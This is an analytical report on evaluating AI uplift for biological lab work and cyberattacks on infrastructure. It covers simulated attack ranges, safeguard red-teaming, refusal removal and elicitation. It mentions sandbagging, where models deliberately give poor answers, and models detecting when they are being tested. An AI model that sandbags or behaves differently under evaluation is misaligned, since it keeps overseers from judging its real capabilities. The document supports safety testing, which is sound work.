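In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, announced a laboratory trial with OpenAI. The trial would test how much GPT-4o helped experts with standard experiments, including when they used its vision and voice features.

The trial changed considerably over the next year, while the two organisations worked on what Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) calls "the groundwork for safeguards". Volunteers found the voice and camera version distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The researchers switched to OpenAI's o1 model with typed questions, and tested beginners instead of experts.

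*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports the results of the pilot. Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work spent about three days trying to get a common bacterium to make a harmless protein. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with o1 and two without it had made the right protein.

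These differences are far too small to show whether the model had an effect. If it had none and seven of the ten people were going to finish anyway, a random split would put at least four of them in the model group half the time. The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed any real gap. They say the trial was too small for statistically significant results.

They go further and argue that such trials shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would prefer detailed records of where people go wrong. The red-button mistakes support part of their case, because seeing those mistakes led the researchers to suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. The researchers would never have got that idea from a success rate. But a government deciding whether a model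 is too dangerous to release needs to estimate how much it helps, and it can't do that from ten people's anecdotes.

Most of the pilot's internet group eventually finished the task, so a model had little room to improve on their performance. The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI. The next trial used such a task and had the opposite problem.

### The 2025 trial of 153 novices

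*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using models.

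Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training. They had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could repeat each task as often as they liked. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive to producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

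Four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent to succeed with models and 12 per cent without. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the model group could use o3 whenever they wanted.

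The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies might well welcome a finding of no uplift, but they had little opportunity to produce one, because the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and the people assessing samples didn't know which group each came from. The team lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended, but before anyone had matched results to groups.

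The model group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Even if models had no effect, four independent tests would have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

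They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and found that, at 21 of them, more people in the model group than in the comparison group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five, so a small early lead can show up at every later step.

### What the null result rules out

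The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on the main outcome, because so few people in either group succeeded. Suppose that each group has *n* people, and that the true completion rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> without models and *p*<sub>2</sub> with them. By the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when

*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> = 2.8 × √((*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*).

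The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, which gives a four-in-five chance of reaching it. With *n* = 76 and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.066, the equation holds when *p*<sub>2</sub> is about 0.22. A trial of this size would therefore have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement only if models more than tripled the completion rate, from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. The table applies the same formula to other effects.

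| True completion rate with models | Multiple of the 6.6% rate | Chance of detection with 76 people per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 | 9% | About 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 | 28% | About 320 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 69% | About 100 |
| 22% | 3.3 | 80% | About 76 |

Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which makes improvement easier to detect and reduces the 22 per cent in this formula to about 20. They calculate that they had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, for which 75 people per group would have been enough.

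The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or raising it to about 17 per cent. A fivefold increase is very unlikely, but a doubling is possible and would double the expected harm from the same number of attempts. The trial therefore gives little reassurance to an official worried about an effect of that size.

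To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5 per cent probability that models help at all. This is probably the best single estimate. However, it deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the results surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

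Making success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages would make overall success about 2.7 times as likely. But real stages are correlated, and the same statistical model gives an estimate of only 1.32 times for the three central tasks together.

### Hands-on knowledge or bad advice?

Novices with models did far better at on-screen tasks in Zhang's study, but the benefit in Hong's laboratory study was modest at most. The obvious explanation is that text can't teach manual skills. The Los Alamos researchers agree, and say that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, also says that producing a deadly agent is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

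Some of Hong's evidence supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what careful technique looks like. Models can examine photographs, but 40 per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded one. Over the eight weeks, people using models came to think them less helpful, while people without models became more confident that models would have helped.

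But the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This happened especially in the DNA assembly task, where models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. SecureBio and RAND researchers later analysed participants' conversations with the models and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

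The cell task is further evidence that hands-on skill is not the whole explanation. More than half of the internet group succeeded at it without a model or a teacher, though experts had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it by working beside someone who can already do it.

The explanation matters because better models would give less bad advice but might do little to fix clumsy technique. The UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested in 2025 could look up genetic sequences but still struggled to complete a whole design, so this weakness wasn't limited to Active Site's participants. If design mistakes caused much of the failure in Hong's trial, the null result may already be out of date. A future trial could separate the explanations by adding a third group that receives a correct protocol written by an expert. If that group also failed, technique would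 be the likely cause. If most of the group succeeded, a model that gave equally good advice could presumably help people just as much.

A third possibility is that people used the models poorly. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices using models scored 28 per cent on SecureBio's virology test in Zhang's study, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices therefore got at most about half of what the best models could offer, although part of the gap arises because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used. Testing the models alone would have missed this loss, which is a strong reason to run trials with people.

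Using the models more may not improve people's results. The UK institute reports that, in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates. More motivated people may both ask more questions and succeed more often, and random assignment doesn't correct for this when researchers compare people within the same group. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at the cell task.

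### What trials leave out

Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant methods, so their result is weak evidence about skilled users, who are better at spotting wrong answers. In a project by OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed improvements to a harmless laboratory method over several rounds of experiments and came up with a new mechanism. That suggests a model can contribute more when competent people do the physical work, but the project had no control group, so it can't show how much more. Trials with experts are difficult because experts are scarce and expensive, but they are worth attempting because a score on a question set can't show whether a model helps a novice, an expert or neither.

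An attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks. Extra time might reduce the advantage of having a model. The Los Alamos pilot offers weak evidence of this, because the internet group caught up somewhat on the second attempt. In Hong's trial, people with models succeeded at the cell task about six days earlier on average. If the others would have succeeded eventually, the model mainly saved time. On harder tasks, extra time could increase the advantage, because people with models had generally progressed further when the trial ended and might have gone on to finish. Fixed question sets are less informative about the effect of extra time, because they don't show what people do after an experiment fails.

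A trial's results can go out of date before they are published. Participants in Active Site's trial began with models from the first half of 2025, got access to GPT-5 partway through, and finished six months before the paper appeared. No laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to be public. Testers can run a question set on a new model within days, whereas a trial needs ethical approval, a laboratory, volunteers and months of preparation.

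The Los Alamos researchers propose a sensible compromise. A few large trials would show where models help people, and test-writers would then turn those points into questions to put to every new model. Most benchmarks lack evidence that they measure something useful, and the trials would supply it for these questions. Large trials would be expensive, though, because detecting a 1.4-fold effect on an outcome as rare as the one Hong measured would take about 3,300 people. Training that many people in laboratory methods would also spread some of the skills being tested. Researchers would do better to choose tasks that perhaps a fifth of the control group can complete, or to measure progress through each stage.

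Britain may soon have the money for more trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026, partly to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab will have £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies' models would be the obvious ones to test, so the lab should register its trials in advance and publish the results whatever they show.

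No trial can ethically test the real task, however well funded it is. Active Site used harmless materials that were unrelated from one task to the next, and an ethics board approved the trial. The Los Alamos researchers would also rule out any task in which a likely mistake could create a hazard. These precautions make trials less realistic. Hong's participants received a working laboratory and its supplies, and nobody asked them to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the supplies and combine the tasks without being noticed, so success in the trial wouldn't prove that the same person could succeed outside it.

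Question sets are even further from the real task than laboratory trials, because nobody has to do anything with the answers. Laboratory trials let researchers observe some of the practical obstacles. Similar trials should be possible in chemistry, using harmless compounds in place of dangerous ones, but they would be of little use for nuclear weapons because volunteers can't practise on a small, harmless version of an enrichment plant.

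## Testbeds for attacks on power grids and other infrastructure

An "AI threat to infrastructure" can mean that a model used by a utility fails or comes under attack, or that a model helps someone attack the utility. An example of the first is an intruder tampering with the data of a model that a grid operator uses to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand. This could leave the operator short of power, even though the model has no hacking ability. An example of the second is a chatbot that no utility has ever used helping an intruder break into a control room.

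The two dangers overlap when a utility lets an AI agent, a model that can use software and take actions by itself, control equipment. An intruder might then manipulate the agent into attacking the plant. The damage would depend on how easily people can manipulate the agent and how much it can do inside the network, so testers need to measure both.

Much of the official work concerns the AI models that utilities use, which generally need different tests from models that might help an attacker. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT* describes joint advice for operators who put AI into operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The advice covers staff training, testing and human oversight, but not whether a chatbot could help an attacker. The Department of Energy's National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) works on both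 problems. With Cornell Tech, NLR is developing a red-teaming method for AI models used in power distribution and microgrids. Separately, NLR tests how attackers could use AI models against operational technology.

The Center for AI Security Research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee uses a tool called Lantern to evaluate adversarial attacks and planned another, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said in the article that people must understand models' vulnerabilities before they can claim to deploy AI safely. That suggests the centre mostly studies whether models are safe to use, though the article also connects Lantern with cyberattacks on infrastructure. The article gives no results.

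### Mjölnir

The Department of Energy's cybersecurity office has built two infrastructure testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced the older one, Mjölnir, in April 2026. Mjölnir is for testing the models that utilities use. A utility or supplier uploads a model and runs attacks on it to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or expose private data, and how it performs when something fails.

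In an invented example, two models detect faults on power lines. On ordinary data, model A is right 97 per cent of the time and model B 94 per cent. When testers tamper with the readings, A's accuracy falls to 60 per cent and B's to 88. If a share *q* of all readings has been tampered with, A's accuracy is 97 − 37*q* and B's is 94 − 6*q*. A is therefore more accurate overall as long as *q* is below 3/31, or about 10 per cent.

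B could easily be the safer model, even though A looks like the better choice since tampering with 10 per cent of readings would be a very large attack. An attacker would tamper when a wrong answer does the most damage, and an average gives all mistakes equal weight.

Leaks need a separate test, because a model can resist tampering and still reveal its training data. A tester could take customer records, half of which the developer used in training, and try to tell from the model's behaviour which ones were used. Guessing would get about 50 per cent right, while a score of 80 per cent would mean a serious leak. A score of 50 per cent shows only that this method of extracting data failed.

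### Stormbreaker

Stormbreaker, released in July 2026, extends Mjölnir to language models and agents working in power systems and operational technology. Operators can use it to test how well a model supports defence and how an adversary could use one. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, while performance also depends on the system instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on skills, the available tools and the target environment.

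"Configuration transfer" means changing one or more of these parts while keeping the rest fixed. Suppose a model has to find a faulty device in a simulated substation, and testers give it 20 attempts with each set-up. These numbers are invented:

| Set-up | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Basic | 4 of 20 |
| Basic, with a network search tool | 6 of 20 |
| Basic, with the equipment manual | 13 of 20 |
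| Basic, with both | 19 of 20 |

The manual raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 27, so it almost certainly helps. The search tool adds 10 points on its own, which could easily be luck, but 30 points when the model also has the manual. A tester who changed only one part at a time would have concluded that the tool was nearly useless.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three options for each of the six parts, there are 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, set-ups, and trying each one 20 times would take 14,580 runs. Changing one part at a time takes only 13 set-ups and 260 runs. Testers will probably have to start with single changes and then combine the promising ones, though an attacker needs only one combination that works.

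"Limit discovery" means making a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Suppose testers add one security barrier at each level, and the model succeeds in 10, 9, 6, 2 and then 0 of ten runs. Its success rate drops below 50% between the third and fourth levels. Because testers can keep adding levels, this method avoids much of the saturation problem in fixed question sets. It also suits the "near-term extrapolations" that Biden's 2023 order called for.

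A model that fails all ten runs at the fifth level may still be able to succeed there occasionally. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, it would fail ten times in a row 35 per cent of the time. The result also applies only to the kind of difficulty the testers added. A model that can't get past five barriers might handle unfamiliar equipment well, and one that can get past them might not.

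The Department of Energy's announcements include no results from either testbed. The best public evidence on whether models can carry out attacks comes from Britain.

### Tasks with a checkable end

In a simulated network, software can check whether a model has completed its task, such as taking control of a particular machine, so nobody has to judge how good its answer sounds.

Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a test in which Frenos, a cybersecurity company, asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, including water and power. Frenos reported that the three best commercial models wrote workable plans between 89.5 and 92.9 per cent of the time. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. A grader might pass a written plan despite these gaps, but they would stop a model that tried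 to carry it out.

Working in an environment can also help a model, because it can detect a failure and try again. But a long task gives it many chances to fail, so a small improvement in its reliability at each step can produce a large increase in completed attacks. If a task has 32 independent steps and the model passes each one 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole task only 19 per cent of the time. If it passes each step 98 per cent of the time, it will complete the task 52 per cent of the time.

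The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) originally relied on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

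### The British simulated attacks

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failures averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

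Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly with so few attempts, so the table uses an exact method. For 3 successes in 10, the low end of the range is the true success rate at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The high end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

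| Model and date of report | Range | Complete runs | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
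| GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time, given 9 successes in 20 runs. The newer version is probably better, though, because it also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete.

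More runs would make the estimated success rates more precise, and they needn't be expensive. Estimating a success rate near 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 80 runs would cost about $7,000. Newer models may cost more.

With a true success rate of just 7 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

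By July 2026, the ability to complete The Last Ones had spread beyond a few companies. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American centres jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed every step once. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

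### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the office network of a company doing commercial research and, despite its name, contains no power plant. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

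OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault ended a twelfth, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

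A set-up mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, which made the range easier than AISI intended. AISI plans to correct this and to test models starting both outside and inside the network. The current result is good evidence about what the Astra models can do once inside a network, but poor evidence about whether they can get in. The mistake also illustrates a general weakness of checking end states, since software can confirm that a model reached the goal without showing that it overcame every obstacle the designers intended.

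AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' skill, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could all improve their performance. But the range also left out things that would make an attack harder, so the results are not a minimum success rate against real companies.

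### Industrial equipment

An attacker often has to get through a company's office network before reaching the machines that control its equipment. AISI's Cooling Tower test range includes both stages. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, so AISI warned that its failure didn't show it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

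Testers often can't tell from a failed run what a model lacks. AISI notes that a model may stall because it can't get past a particular obstacle or because it can't sustain a long plan. Testers could use configuration transfer to distinguish between these causes. If they started the model beyond the office network and it then succeeded, the industrial part hadn't caused the earlier failure.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robotic arm. Between them, the models met all eight of the testers' objectives. In the last test, a model took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required human approval before any physical action.

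This is stronger evidence about industrial systems than a software range alone can provide, but eight out of eight means only that each objective was met at least once, not that every attempt succeeded. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits if potential customers are worried, though its findings are fairly restrained. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done. The main change was speed, since one run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

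### From a simulated network to a real one

Most public ranges have no people defending them. AISI's earlier ranges also had no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model did not need to avoid detection. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of agents in several simulated networks, found that the agents triggered decoys and left warning signs when defences were present.

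If each of 32 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a team that then removed the intruder, the intruder would get through unnoticed 19 per cent of the time. A model that succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts on an undefended network would then succeed in about 12 per cent of attempts on the defended one.

The time a model takes is worth reporting along with its success rate, because defenders have to act before the attack is over. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took most of a day, which would give an alert team a good chance to intervene. In one of Booz Allen's tests, however, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting among the control systems in just over 16 minutes. A small water company with nobody on duty at night might not see the alarm in that time.

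Testers could add human defenders, as military exercises already do. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes preparations for an exercise in which 16 teams would protect a power generation system with close to 70 physical control devices. Repeating such an exercise ten times for every new model would be very expensive. AI defenders would be cheaper, but the result would depend on their skill.

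Simplified equipment can bias a test in either direction. Real networks are larger and messier than a range, and a model may encounter unfamiliar machines in them. But real networks also contain old systems that nobody has updated, and Haigh thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' networks. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes a compromise, connecting grid-scale hardware to simulated parts so that researchers can study a large power system without using a live one.

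An intruder who controls a plant's computers can't necessarily cause physical damage, because plants also have relief valves, devices that cut the power during a fault, and staff who can operate equipment by hand. Some of these safeguards work without any computer that an intruder could reach. In Booz Allen's laboratory, one controller at first rejected a command, and a local setting blocked another command on one run, though the models often found another way. A test that ends when the model gains control of a computer doesn't measure whether it could get past these obstacles.

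Physical safety systems are better at preventing explosions than at preventing outages. If such a system shuts down a power station to protect it, customers still lose its power, which may be all the attacker wanted. Existing protections don't always prevent disruption. Attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

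AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. A model's own score should be a better guide to how much it would help a novice here than in biology, because an agent does most of the work itself. A novice who could direct an unrestricted agent at a network might succeed nearly as often as the agent does on its own. Without it, he would have had almost no chance.

Most beginners can't get such an agent, at least from the leading companies. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled, whereas the public versions have protections against this use. Such protections aren't perfect. The security company Dragos reported that an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations and identify a possible route to a water system. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the system's controls.

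The skills these ranges measure are also useful for defence. When AISI used frontier models to examine its own platform, several of them found critical flaws its staff hadn't known about and have since fixed. Sandia National Laboratories and the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) are using language models to help grid operators detect attacks and locate their source. A high score on an attack range therefore can't show whether a model will make infrastructure less safe overall.

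That depends largely on whether defenders can use the models first and then fix the weaknesses they find. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best restricted ones in cyber capability. This gives defenders a head start of a few months before attackers can get similar capability from models without enforceable safeguards. An office can update most of its computers in that time, but a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller, and some old equipment has no update to install. Utilities are therefore likely to benefit less from the head start than most other organisations, even with access to the same models.

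## Whether a test reaches what a model can do

A model that passes a test can do the task, barring luck, leaked answers or a faulty test. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, as AISI warned when Claude Mythos Preview first failed AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. The testers may not have drawn out the model's best work. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and any ability the testers miss is the elicitation gap.

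How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the quality of the elicitation. Let *c* be the chance, before the test, that a model has a dangerous capability, and *e* the chance that the test would reveal the capability if it were there. If a model without the capability never passes, the chance that a model has it despite failing is

*c*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *ce*).

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a capability, and *e* is the chance that it passes the test if it does. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability falls to 33 per cent when *e* is 0.5, and to 9 per cent when *e* is 0.9. In both cases, a pass shows that the model has the capability. Nobody knows *e* for a real test, but testers can look for things that lower it.

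The conclusion that a model can't do a task because it failed a test depends on several assumptions. One is that the model tried, and neither refused nor held back. Another is that the testers gave it good instructions, the right tools and enough time and computing power. The conclusion also assumes that nobody else will get better results from the model, for instance by training it further, and that people will use the version that the testers examined. Each of these assumptions has failed in published tests or experiments.

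### Testing with and without safeguards

Refusal is the easiest failure to recognise. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it beat the human experts.

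Testers therefore learn most by running the same test on a version with safeguards and a version without them.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model is capable, and its safeguards don't stop this use |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model is capable, and its safeguards held against these testers |
| Fails | Fails | The model lacks the capability, or the elicitation was poor |
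| Fails | Succeeds | Something was probably wrong with the test of the unprotected version |

Testing the unprotected versions that developers give CAISSI is useful because safeguards can fail after release or be removed by someone who steals the model's weights. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests without safeguards are worth running even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get past the safeguards, because governments have to prepare for the worst case. Weapons scientists also have only a few weeks with a model, and they have more time to find out what it can do if they don't have to get past its filters.

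Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the deeper access the company gave the two governments' testers. They received versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. They also had prototypes of the safeguards before launch, internal documents on how these worked and where they were weak, and live scores from the classifiers that detect dangerous conversations. At critical times they were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff.

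The testers found several weaknesses, and one led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only that attack. The company concludes that sustained access reveals more than a single evaluation. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how much testers found with more limited access, and it has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. Most of its examples concern safeguards. For capability tests, the most useful form of access was probably the "helpful-only" version of the model, which isn't trained to refuse requests and let the testers score harmful outputs precisely.

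Even a helpful-only model may perform below its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training a model not to refuse might remove only the open refusals and leave it giving poor answers instead. That would be worse for a tester than a refusal, because a poor answer looks like a lack of knowledge.

### Prompts, tools and computing

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version on some tasks requiring a model to act by itself. Prompts that work well for one model may also work badly for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, compared with questions chosen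 for each model. The best and worst of 12 models differed by only 0.13, so a poor choice of prompts could easily change their order.

Missing tools have a similar effect. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests.

The best measurements of the gap between a model's test results and what it can do concern how much computing the model may use. Models process text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and testers normally limit how many a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models for AISI with much larger limits than usual.

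| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
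| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. None of the five tests concerns weapons, so the table does not show how large the gap would be on biological or chemical questions. A bigger limit probably helps more on questions that need long reasoning than on those that need a remembered fact.

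McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit many answers and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. When they also told the model whether each answer was correct, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points, compared with 8.3 without this feedback. A network intruder gets such feedback because they can see whether an attack worked. A novice following laboratory instructions learns that the instructions were wrong only after the experiment fails, and perhaps not even then. The smaller gain is therefore a better guide for biology, but it is still too high because a real user wouldn't know which of the model's answers to trust.

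Testers can check whether their limit is hiding anything by measuring how fast the score is still rising when the model reaches it. If *y*(*B*) is the score with a limit of *B* tokens, the gain for a tenfold increase in tokens is roughly

(*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

If the last doubling of the token limit raised a score from 60 to 63 per cent, the score was rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything under 1 point as levelling off. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were above that rate at 50 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated office network, were still improving at 100 million. AISI uses larger token limits than most testers, but its cyber results probably still understate what these models can do.

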